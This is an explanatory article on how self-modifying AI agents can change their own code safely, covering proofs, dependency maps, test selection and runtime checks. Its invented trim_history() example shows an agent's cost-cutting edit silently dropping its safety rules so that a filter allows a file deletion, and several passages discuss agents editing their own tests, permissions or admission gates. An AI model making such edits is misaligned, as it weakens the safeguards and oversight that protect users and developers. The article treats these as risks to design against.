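# Safe self-modification of AI systems' own code: proofs, dependency maps, tests and runtime checks

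## What it means for an AI system to change its own code

An AI system modifies itself when it changes the software it runs on and later runs use the changed version. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that stored its own problem-solving rules as pieces of code and could rewrite them and try them out. It relied heavily on its user, who had to interpret the results and discard the rules that led nowhere, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Language models now do this kind of rewriting on a much larger scale, and at least one widely used product consists largely of code it produced itself.

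### The base model and the harness

A present-day AI agent has two parts, a base model and a harness. The base model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs text. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers. The harness is the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory, control code, and the context handling that selects what text the model sees. Ren and colleagues and some others call the harness a "scaffold".

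Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug. The harness combines its standing instructions, the user's request and the conversation so far into one text and sends it to the model. The model responds with a command. The harness checks whether the agent has permission to run the command, runs it if so, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. When the conversation grows too long for the model to process, the harness shortens it. The model retains nothing between calls, so it can't use anything the harness leaves out of the text.

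*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this arrangement. A model M with a harness H works in an environment E and produces a record of what it did, which an assessment J scores. An update procedure takes a batch of these records and returns a new harness, or the old one if no revision passes. M and J stay fixed throughout. The system may rewrite its own internal critics, but not the final assessment. This restriction is an assumption of the scheme, and a real system follows it only if its developers build it in.

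Editing the harness needs no retraining, works even for customers who reach a model only through a company's paid interface, and produces versions that people can read and compare, which they cannot do with weights. The gains can be large. Wei and colleagues report that on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet work, the small model GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.89% with its initial setup and 77.58% after an optimiser had revised its written skills and its runtime code, including output checks and recovery from failed tool calls. The stronger GPT-5.5 reached 76.20% with a different optimiser that edited only skills. The comparison shows how much an agent's performance depends on things other than the weights, but it does not hold cost equal, so it cannot show that the small model is better value.

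### What a system can edit

Harness edits differ in how far their effects travel.

| What changes | An example | Where the effects can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and stored notes | Adding "run the tests before you finish" to the standing instructions | Every model call that includes the text |
| Tools | Writing a function that searches a code repository | Runs in which the model uses the tool |
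| Workflow | Sending each proposed fix to a second model call for review | The steps that come after the new one |
| Core code | Rewriting the function that shortens the conversation | Every part that uses the function's output |
| The editing procedure | Changing how the system proposes, judges or accepts edits | Every later edit |

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, rank such changes by depth, from assets (memory, skills, tools and context) through architecture to the model's weights. A deeper change influences more decisions and is harder to reverse, and its effects are harder to trace back to it. Wei and colleagues mainly distinguish edits to material that the harness reads, such as instructions and the order of steps, from edits to code that it executes. Both schemes are useful, but neither measures how dangerous a given edit is. For example, one sentence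 in a system prompt, the standing instructions included in every call, can do more damage than a new tool that the model seldom uses.

Wei and colleagues also point out that a change to shared context, scheduling or error recovery can alter the inputs of components that nobody edited. A component can therefore break even though its own code is unchanged. An edit to the editing procedure (the bottom row of the table) can weaken the scrutiny that all later edits receive.

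### Changes that later runs inherit

Most of the code changes a coding agent makes are ordinary work that leaves the agent itself unchanged. Repairing a customer's website, for example, changes only the website. Zhou and colleagues insist on this distinction, and therefore that a successful repair is evidence about the repaired program but provides little evidence about whether the agent has improved.

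Some changes to the agent itself also expire with the task. An agent may write a helper script, use it to finish a repair and discard it. The same script becomes a self-modification once the harness stores it and loads it in later runs. Wei and colleagues apply a similar test to context handling. Shortening a conversation under a fixed rule doesn't change the harness, but changing the rule can count as a revision. A system still qualifies under their definition if a human must approve each revision.

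In one reported case, the lasting part of the change is easy to see. In a simulated office job, spreadsheets from a company's regional branches differed in language but needed similar calculations. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with a plugin that let it make and keep tools, wrote itself functions for looking up and summarising data in batches. On the first task its tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but it took 54.9% longer and used 15.7% more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The savings began with the second task and came to 110,351 tokens after five. The two sets of figures disagree about the resources used on the first task, so the amounts are uncertain, but extra work at first and savings later are what one would expect of any inherited change. A fault in one of those tools would also have carried over to later tasks.

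The term self-modification carries no promise of improvement. An edit that makes the system worse is a self-modification too, if later runs load it.

### How common this is

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code as a research preview. The 80% figure counts lines that reached production and that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers the lower figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated files, which no person wrote either.

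The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing gives a newer figure. It attributes more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026 to Claude but does not define a contribution, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The two figures don't show whether Claude's share rose over the summer.

Neither figure measures self-modification, because a company's codebase contains much more than its agent's harness. Claude Code is a closer case, since it is a harness around Claude that its developers use to write its next version. In June 2026 its head, Boris Cherny, described it as "100% written by Claude Code" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code by hand'*). The team's own account from October puts the share at about 90 percent (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Cherny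 also said that on many mornings he finds pull requests (proposed code changes) that Claude thought of and tested overnight, so the idea for an edit sometimes comes from the system too.

How much people review is more complicated. In June, Cherny said that Claude reviews the code and a human still approves it. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* likewise describes engineers across the company as "owning final approval", although an internal version of Claude Tag, an assistant in the chat program Slack, merges more than half of all code. Willison noted in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026) that this assistant lands 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering pull requests.

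By October the Claude Code team had made approval depend on risk. Every change goes through automated tests, a review by several Claude agents and a separate security review, and a classifier then sets how many people must approve it. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the team's account, lists the thresholds. Changes to documentation, wording and internal features need no human approval, nor do additions behind a flag (a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release). Ordinary product changes and changes to sensitive areas such as caching and the system prompt need approval from one person, and changes to the riskiest code need approval from two.

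Claude Code writes most of its own code. Humans review the changes selectively, and approval does not mean that anyone read every line. Wang calls line-by-line reading by hand at this pace "incredibly difficult if not impossible". In Anthropic's main code repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, the number of changes per day rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the Claude Code codebase. Anthropic now sells a similar arrangement through its Claude Ship tools, which approve a customer's routine changes and pass the most sensitive ones to people. The company acknowledges that the tools can miss bugs and, as TechRadar's *Good news for AI coders* reports, recommends starting the approval tool in observe-only mode.

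Research agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and Ouroboros rewrite their own source code by design.

### An invented example: trim_history()

In an invented example, an agent's harness contains a function named trim_history(), which shortens the conversation to save tokens, which model providers charge for. The function keeps the first message and the 39 most recent ones. The first message holds the agent's rules, including one that it must never delete a customer's files without asking. The agent is told to cut costs, so it rewrites trim_history() to keep only the 20 most recent messages.

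Two parts of the harness use trim_history(). The planner, which chooses the next step, calls it directly, and a search of the code for the function's name will find that call. The planner gets its own instructions from elsewhere, so it loses nothing it needs. The safety filter, which compares each proposed action with the rules, also uses the function, but the name doesn't appear in the filter's code. The filter reads the name from a configuration file, looks up the function and treats the first message it returns as the rules, but nobody documented that this message has to be there.

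The agent runs all the tests, and they pass. The planner's tests use ten-message conversations, for which the old and new versions return the same result. The filter's tests use a ready-made conversation and never call trim_history(). The change goes live. In the first conversation to reach 21 messages, trim_history() drops the rules. The filter then treats an ordinary message as the rules, finds nothing in it about deleting files, and allows a deletion.

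The filter's failure is a regression, meaning that something that worked before a change fails after it. Developers usually count regressions with pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the change and should still pass afterwards. Every test in the example is of this kind and none fails, so the count misses the regression. A specification, which is a precise statement of what code must do, would have helped because a proof or a test can check the code against it. Here it would have stated that trim_history() always returns the first message. Without a specification, a developer can still write a characterisation test, which records what the existing code does, whether or not that is what it should do. Such a test with a 50-message conversation would have flagged the new version. It would also have flagged every harmless change to how the function shortens the history, and someone would have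 had to tell the harmful change from the harmless ones.

A dependency map records which parts of a program call, import or test which others. Change impact analysis is the use of this map to find what a planned change could affect. A map that lists only direct calls would include the planner but miss the filter, which is linked through a configuration file.

The evaluator, which may be a set of tests, a benchmark or a scoring program, judges whether a change is an improvement. The admission gate then keeps or rejects the change. Here both worked as their designers intended. The evaluator consisted of the test suite and a token count, and the gate admitted any edit that passed the tests and lowered the count.

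Runtime validation means judging a change by watching the changed system run, either live or on replayed past cases. The agent's developers could have replayed last month's long conversations through the new version and compared the filter's decisions with the old ones. Rollback means restoring the state that existed before the change. Ren and colleagues describe an algorithm from the 1990s that backtracked to undo self-modifications when they failed to speed up the system's long-term reward. In the example, rollback would bring back the old trim_history() within seconds, but it would not restore the customer's files.

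### Three questions and five positions

When is a change like this safe to make, and what must be done first? Can runtime validation replace an understanding of the software, or does it only reveal problems after they have harmed someone, when understanding the software would have revealed them at the start?

Some people argue that an AI system should change its code only after proving that the change meets a specification, because a proof also covers cases that nobody thought to try. Advocates of dependency mapping require less than a proof. They want the system to know what depends on a piece of code before editing it, because an edit can cause faults through dependencies that nobody traced. Those who favour testing reply that no one fully understands a large program, and that a system can improve steadily by trying changes and keeping the ones that score well. Others rely on observing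 the change in real use, which exposes faults that nobody thought to test for, provided that few users receive the change at first and it can be rolled back quickly. A fifth group does not specify how the system should check its edits, but insists that it must be unable to edit the tests, permissions and rollback machinery.

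## The case for proving a change safe before making it

A test checks one input at a time, while a proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. A proof that trim_history() always returns the first message would have covered the 21-message conversation that no test contained. Partly for this reason, people who take the strictest position on self-modification want a proof before the system changes anything. They also argue that a system that edits itself takes the same risk many times. If each edit had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing lasting damage, a million edits would carry about a 63% chance of at least one such failure. They doubt that testing or ordinary human judgement can make the chance per edit low enough.

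Proof here means a formal proof, a list of statements each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program can check every step.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave this position its purest form in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The paper describes a hypothetical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The name honours the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

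The machine starts with two pieces of software. One interacts with the outside world and may be quite bad at it. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements. The designer supplies it with six groups of axioms:

- hardware axioms, which describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one step to the next
- reward axioms, which fix the inputs that count as reward or punishment and the cost of computation and of actions
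- environment axioms, which express whatever the designer knows about how the world responds, if only a set of possible probability distributions
- the standard axioms of arithmetic, probability and string manipulation
- initial state axioms, which describe the contents of memory at the start, including the machine's own code
- utility axioms, which define the goal.

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, since it is possible to write a program that prints its own text.

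The goal is usually to maximise expected future reward:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each step, t is the current time and T is the end of the machine's lifetime. Computation also counts against the utility, so a long search for proofs can lower it.

The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Each program has a prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. In round i, the searcher runs every program w whose probability P(w) is at least 2^(−i) and allows it 2^i × P(w) steps. If some program w can find the needed proof in f steps, the whole search takes at most a constant multiple of f steps. That constant is proportional to 1/P(w), which is about 10^30 for a program of 100 binary instructions.

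These small programs can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as fetching an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording the observed contents of memory as a fact. None of the instructions can insert an invalid step. Another instruction stores a candidate rewrite, called switchprog. The instruction check() then tests whether the last line of the proof has the required form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

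u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 0)

If check() finds a target theorem before time t₁, it sets switchbit to 1 and transfers control to switchprog, which may overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher. If switchbit is 0, the machine carries on as before. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time.

Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal because the machine has to prove that switching now is better than waiting for any rewrite it would find later. The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of waiting, which includes the value of those later rewrites because a machine that waits still has its proof searcher and might find a better one. The proof also covers edits made after the switch. If switchprog damaged the proof searcher so that it made harmful changes next year, the utility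 of switching would be lower and the inequality might be false.

The result is optimal only relative to the utility function, the axioms (which Schmidhuber assumes to be consistent) and the initial proof searcher. The machine skips any improvement it cannot prove, and it may never find a proof. The theorem is about usefulness, so it covers safety only if the designer has put safety into the utility function. A machine whose utility function counted tokens and ignored customers' files could prove that a harmful edit was an improvement. Schmidhuber also allows a weaker target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, which is closer to what an admission gate needs because it requires only that the change does not make things worse.

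Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. For a present-day agent, the hardest part would probably be the environment axioms, which would have to cover the users and the base model. Nobody has axioms from which to derive how either will respond to a new prompt.

### Proof-carrying code

A more modest version of the idea ran on real computers in the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer, require a proof with any code it received from an untrusted source.

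Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) sets out the procedure. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each, for example that a program reads only certain parts of memory. The producer of the code computes a logical formula from the code and the policy. A proof of this formula guarantees that the code obeys the policy, so the producer proves it and sends the proof with the code. The receiver recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks the proof against it. If somebody has altered the code on the way, the formula changes and the old proof will usually fail. If the proof still fits, the altered code also obeys the policy. After this check, the code can run as often as needed without further checks.

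The checker only has to confirm that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones, so it need not understand the code. Necula estimated that a simple implementation of the checker's core would take a couple of pages. The code's producer does the harder work of constructing the proof. In one trial, Necula used the method for packet filters, small programs that run inside the kernel and select network traffic for an application. Hand-written machine-level filters with proofs attached ran ten times as fast as filters interpreted in a restricted language, the usual safe method.

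In a self-modifying system, the agent would be the producer and the admission gate the receiver. The agent could be unreliable, or even hostile, and its edit could be too long for anyone to read. This partly answers the question of whether a system must understand its software before changing it. Whoever admits the change need not understand how the code works, but whoever writes the policy must know what the code must never do.

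Necula expected the proofs to be hard to produce. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats, and finding good invariants is very hard in general. He doubted that his way of generating proofs would scale to programs of realistic size, and he had more hope for compilers that would produce a proof along with the code.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Critics sometimes object that this theorem shows verification to be impossible.

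No tool can always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. To see why, take any program P and build a new one that first runs P in a sealed environment, where it can't touch real files, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when P finishes, so a tool that could always predict deletion could also decide, for every program, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

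An admission gate can work without such a tool by admitting only the changes that arrive with a valid proof, since checking a finished proof always comes to an end. It will, however, refuse some safe changes. Schmidhuber accepts this limitation for the Gödel machine, and adds that Rice's theorem is about infinite domains, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. Engineers can also restrict the programs they admit. Necula's packet filters could jump only forwards, so every filter was certain to finish.

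Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, draws the same distinction for a learner that asks a teacher questions and must determine when it can safely stop. In one of Lu's examples, the unknown rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and outputs whether the sum is odd. Asking about 1, 2 and 4 is enough to determine the output for every number, but asking about 3, 5 and 6 is not, because the answers for 3 and 5 already determine the answer for 6. Lu proves that no general procedure can work out a sufficient set of questions from arbitrary program code, even though using such a set is simple once somebody supplies it. Although this result is about learning, the lesson also applies to editing code, because people who know how a particular program is built can supply information that no general algorithm could extract from all programs.

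### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A subtler problem arises when the change affects the part of the system that does the proving. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They imagine an agent that acts only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action achieves its goal. The agent considers replacing itself with a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The successor may be faster or smarter, so the agent can't predict which actions it will choose. The agent can establish only that the successor won't take an action unless T proves that the action achieves the goal.

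To approve the successor, the agent must get from "T proves that this action achieves the goal" to "this action achieves the goal". Anyone who trusts T would take that step without hesitation. But T itself usually cannot, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement φ:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

So T can justify the step for a particular action only if it already proves that this action achieves the goal. The agent would have to check all of its successor's actions in advance, which would defeat the purpose of building a successor. Adding the step to T for every statement doesn't help, because by Löb's theorem T would then prove every statement, including false ones.

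This matters for the Gödel machine because, to prove that a rewrite will be good for all later rewrites, it has to show that the changes its new proof searcher accepts as proven useful really will be useful. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent in this position cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it uses now. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, since it applies only to rewrites that the machine has found a proof for, but there may be fewer of those than one would hope.

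The simplest way around this problem is to give the agent stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₁ consist of T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, but that successor cannot approve another that also uses T₀. Repeating the construction gives T₂, T₃ and so on. Each replacement moves down one level, so an agent that starts with T₁₀ can replace itself ten times.

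Logicians have proposed better solutions. *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions two earlier constructions of an endless series of agents, where each agent can justify activating the next and the agents' deductive power never falls below a chosen level. It also proposes its own solution, which replaces truth with the weaker notion of assertibility. Paul Christiano and colleagues (2013) let a system assign probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and accept a very small error in what it concludes about itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a partial workaround, and concludes that Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle limit recursive self-improvement but do not rule it out.

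*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules of reasoning instead. Löb's theorem follows from three assumptions about an agent that can reason about its own beliefs: it believes what follows from its beliefs, it believes that it has those beliefs, and it believes whatever its logic proves. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief include all three. The paper constructs two weaker logics that avoid the obstacle and argues that they still describe a rational agent.

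All of these constructions are theoretical. For software, *Paradoxes of rational agency* also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to restrict the parts of its source code that the machine may rewrite. If the admission gate stays fixed, the new version of the system can propose further changes, but the old gate still decides on them. The system then never has to prove that a new gate is trustworthy, and people outside the system vouch for the old one. This gives up the ability to improve every part of the machine, which Schmidhuber considered essential. It also doesn't solve what *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as the harder version of the problem, building a successor that is more intelligent than the system itself and still trustworthy.

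The Löbian obstacle does not arise for most harness edits. For example, a proof that trim_history() returns the first message requires reasoning only about lists of messages, not about what the agent will prove later.

### What a proof about trim_history() would cover

Suppose that the developers had demanded a proof for every change to trim_history(), and had written this specification:

For every conversation c with at least one message, the first message of trim_history(c) is the first message of c.

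The agent's new version keeps the 20 most recent messages, which include the first message only if the conversation has 20 messages or fewer. With 21 messages, the result begins with the second, so the specification is false and no proof exists. The gate would have blocked the change even if the agent had not known that the safety filter existed.

But nobody had documented that the filter needs the first message. Developers who thought of trim_history() as a way to save tokens might well have written a different specification, requiring the result to have at most 40 messages, all from the original conversation and in their original order. The new version meets this specification for every possible conversation, so the agent could have supplied a valid proof, the gate would have admitted the change, and the filter would still have failed. A proof that code meets its specification doesn't show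 that the specification captures what people intended.

The developers could instead specify the outcome they care about, which is that the agent never deletes a customer's files without asking. They can't prove that the base model will ask, because nobody has a usable formal description of what it will output. But they could try to prove a property of the harness, such as that no delete command runs without a recorded confirmation from the user. That property would hold whatever the model did. If the filter is ordinary code, the proof would also need the fact that trim_history() returns the rules, so trying to write it would have revealed the undocumented dependency. The need to establish such dependencies is perhaps the best argument for proving properties of whole systems, and it is also why these proofs take so much work.

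### AI-written proofs in 2025 and 2026

For a long time, the main practical objection was expense. AI has reduced it a great deal, though unevenly. In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code with a machine-checked proof that it met them (*A benchmark for vericoding*). The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, a language whose verifier fills in many proof steps automatically, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in Lean. On pure Dafny verification, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% within a year.

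Proofs about real systems are harder. *TLAPS-Bench* (November 2026) contains 70 statements to prove about 12 system designs written in the specification language TLA+. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol at its highest effort setting, proved 31 of them, or 44.3%. Success depended heavily on the choice of invariants, which Necula had identified as the difficulty in 1997. The proofs were also about designs, and a program may not match its design.

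With expert guidance, AI agents have gone much further. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel that was not designed for verification. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. The two researchers designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and their prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper. They did not have to read the proofs, because a proof checker checked them.

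The xv6 proof covers several processor cores running at once and sharing memory. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks built from Coq proofs almost entirely leave out both concurrency and shared memory. It lists success rates for earlier automated systems, such as 33% on about 11,900 theorems and 48% on a set of 100. The benchmarks omit these difficulties, so the rates are a poor guide to what guided agents can do on a single important program.

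Even this proof has gaps of the kind that trim_history() illustrates. The main theorem restricts what the system may print on the console but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that never printed would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to check that it did produce output. They also found a bug in the formal model of the processor on which the proof rests. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that AI agents wrote and verified in Ada/SPARK, estimates that the cost of such assurance has fallen by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. The prover still missed some faults, which only test cases, trials with other real systems and human review of the specifications could catch.

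### Proofs about an agent's own code

Few self-modifying agents have applied any of this to themselves, though several use a proof checker on their output. The agent in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) rewrites its own workflow for proving theorems. Lean checks each proof, but the rewritten workflow only has to pass a basic check that it runs and returns results in the expected form. *AIProver* (2026) also evolves its harness and uses Lean to certify the resulting mathematics. Such a harness could lose a safety rule and still produce valid proofs.

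Most of the agents named after Gödel have dropped the proof requirement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on benchmarks, and *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate. Schmidhuber himself co-authored *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues), which estimates an agent's potential for further self-improvement without proving it.

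The closest thing to an exception comes from Amazon. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) wrote an agent harness in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and proved theorems about the harness's own safety checks. One theorem shows that a file tool cannot name a path that leads outside the agent's permitted directories, and another shows that an agent cannot grant itself new permissions. The theorems hold whatever the base model does, even if an attacker controls it.

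An L3M agent can extend its harness by writing a new tool as a Lean program. When the agent next starts, the harness checks that the program contains no unsafe constructs or added axioms, that it declares every kind of access it uses, and that the agent already has the necessary permissions. A program that fetches a web page without declaring network access fails the check. This resembles proof-carrying code, with the program's type (its formal description of inputs, outputs and permitted effects) serving as the proof. The check limits what a new tool can access, but the tool may still give wrong answers. Eisenach and colleagues have proved properties of the individual checks, but they rely on argument and tests to support the claim that the checks together confine a malicious program.

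Eisenach and colleagues also tried the harness on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with three attempts per task and Claude Opus 5 as the base model throughout. With an ordinary command shell and no review, L3M's success rate was 41.7%. When the agent could take only actions that the harness could undo or whose reach a person had limited in advance, it was 27.0%, and without agent-written tools it was 24.3%. Claude Code, with its permission checks off, reached 59.5%. The drop from 41.7% to 27.0% within the same harness is a better measure of how much the guarantees reduce performance than the gap between L3M and Claude Code, because nobody had tuned L3M for performance. That drop reflects the tight permissions more than the proofs. They report no measured gain from self-improvement.

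An agent with the right permissions could also edit L3M's own source code. An edit that breaks one of the theorems will not compile unless it also weakens the theorem. A proof requirement therefore protects a system only as long as the system cannot rewrite what it has to prove. For this reason, Eisenach and colleagues want someone other than the optimising agent to hold the specification, and want every candidate checked against it, including the assumptions its proofs use.

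## The case for mapping dependencies before a change

To prove that the agent in the trim_history() example never deletes files without asking, someone would first have to find everything the safety filter relies on. Advocates of dependency mapping want a system to search for these dependencies before each edit and then read or test what it finds, without attempting the proof. *Codebase-Memory* (2026), which presents a mapping tool for coding agents, gives "What breaks if I change this function?" as an example of a question these agents face. Without a map, an agent typically needs dozens of searches and file reads to answer it.

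*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) argues that running every test after each edit is too slow for large programs, and that running only the tests near the changed files misses indirect dependencies. A dependency map might also reveal a dependency that no test exercises, such as the one between the safety filter and trim_history().

### Call graphs and change impact analysis

Most dependency maps start from a call graph, in which each function is a node with an arrow to every function it calls. Following the arrows backwards from trim_history() gives its callers, then their callers, and so on.

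A static call graph comes from the program's code, so it covers paths that nobody has ever run, but it may include calls that never happen and miss calls whose target can't be determined from the code. A dynamic call graph contains only calls that really happened while the program was being recorded, so it misses any that occur only in other runs. In our example, a graph recorded in live use would connect the filter with trim_history(), but one recorded during the tests would not, because the filter's tests use a ready-made conversation.

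Chianti, a tool for Java programs built at Rutgers University and IBM, is an early example of change impact analysis with call graphs. As Ren, Shah and colleagues (2003), in *Chianti*, describe the prototype, it first compares the old and new versions of a program and breaks the difference into small "atomic" changes of twelve kinds, such as adding an empty class or changing the body of a method (a function that belongs to a class). It then builds a call graph for each test and looks for overlap with the changes. In the simplest case, a test t is affected if

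Nodes(P, t) ∩ (CM ∪ DM) ≠ ∅

where Nodes(P, t) is the set of methods in the test's call graph for the old program P, CM is the set of changed methods and DM the set of deleted ones. A test also counts as affected if the edit redirects one of its calls to a different method. Finally, for each affected test, Chianti lists the atomic changes that could have altered its behaviour, so that a programmer whose test fails knows where to look.

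Redirected calls need special treatment because the method that a Java call runs often depends on the object's type at run time (dynamic dispatch). Even without dynamic dispatch, an edit can change the behaviour of code whose text stays the same. Suppose main() calls foo() with an object of type Y, and the only existing version of foo() accepts the broader type X. If a programmer adds a second foo() that accepts Y, main() will run the new version. Chianti reports main() as changed even though nobody edited it.

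The prototype's developers tried it on six months of changes to Daikon, a large Java system. Across 20 sets of changes, an average of 62.4% of the tests were potentially affected, but fewer than 6% of the atomic changes affected any one of those tests. The version published in 2004 used dynamic call graphs, according to the patent *Method and system for change classification* (Justia). *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) reports that this version's average was 52% of tests. Chianti was therefore much better at explaining a failure than at predicting which tests were safe to skip. However, each set of changes covered more than a week of work, and a single small edit would probably affect fewer tests.

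### Regression test selection

Developers also use dependency information to decide which tests to rerun after a change, a practice called regression test selection. This can be done without a call graph. In 2015, Gligoric and colleagues tracked which files each test depended on as it ran, so developers needed to rerun a test only if one of those files had changed. Tracking whole files is coarse, but it can cover configuration files, which a call graph leaves out.

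Some agents already work this way. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes an agent that speeds up programs and checks each attempt with a plugin that records which code each test executes. Running only the tests that an edit could affect cut the number of tests by 66–99% on one benchmark and by 47–98% on another. The agent also produced more correct patches than when it chose its own tests. The selected tests came from a curated suite, so some of this improvement may come from better tests rather than from the selection.

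Coding agents may not trace dependencies unless prompted. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) examines a 12-line change to jsoup, a Java library for handling web pages, that required updates to five tests in three files. Codex ran the whole suite to find the failing tests, repaired them, and stopped once everything passed and the tests covered enough of the code. That strategy can't find stale tests, which still pass but no longer check the right behaviour. Tracing what the change affects would at least lead the agent to them.

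### How TDAD scores tests

TDAD, short for Test-Driven Agentic Development, is an open-source tool that brings regression test selection to coding agents. Alonso and colleagues presented it in March 2026. It reads a Python project and builds a graph with four kinds of node (files, functions, classes and tests) and five kinds of edge:

| Edge | Connects |
|---|---|
| CONTAINS | a file to the functions and classes in it |
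| CALLS | a function to a function it calls |
| IMPORTS | a file to a file it imports |
| TESTS | a test to the function or class it exercises |
| INHERITS | a class to the class it extends |

The TESTS edges matter most, but each is an informed guess, because TDAD infers them from names and locations without running any tests. For example, it links test_parser.py to parser.py. If no file has the matching name, it shortens the test file's name step by step until something fits, and if several files fit, it picks the nearest one in the directory tree. Some projects put many tests in one file with an uninformative name such as tests.py, which TDAD links to source files in the nearest parent directory that isn't itself for tests.

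Given a list of changed files, TDAD looks for tests in four ways and gives each test a score:

score = 0.7 × strategy weight + 0.3 × confidence

The strategy weight depends on how the test is related to the changed code, and the confidence (from 0 to 1) depends on how reliable that type of link is.

| How the test is related to the change | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: it tests the changed code | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.665 + 0.300 = 0.965 |
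| Coverage: it depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.560 + 0.150 = 0.710 |
| Transitive: it reaches the changed code through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.490 + 0.168 = 0.658 |
| Import: it imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.350 + 0.135 = 0.485 |

Scores of 0.8 or more count as high, scores from 0.5 to 0.8 as medium and lower scores as low. By default, only direct tests score high. A test found in several ways keeps its highest score, and TDAD selects at most 50 tests unless the user changes the limit. The scores only rank tests and are not probabilities. Alonso and colleagues chose the constants by judgement and later refined them with an automated loop. "Coverage" is a loose name, because TDAD doesn't measure which lines a test executes.

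The agent receives a text file that matches source files with test files, rather than the graph itself, and 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures. So it consults the map after writing a change and before submitting it. Advocates of mapping want the agent to study the dependencies before it decides how to edit, but nothing in this setup requires that.

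It also would not have been enough for trim_history(). TDAD would probably have pointed the agent to the planner's tests and possibly the filter's, but all of those tests pass. The agent would have had to follow the dependency to the filter's code and read it.

### What the map changed in TDAD's experiments

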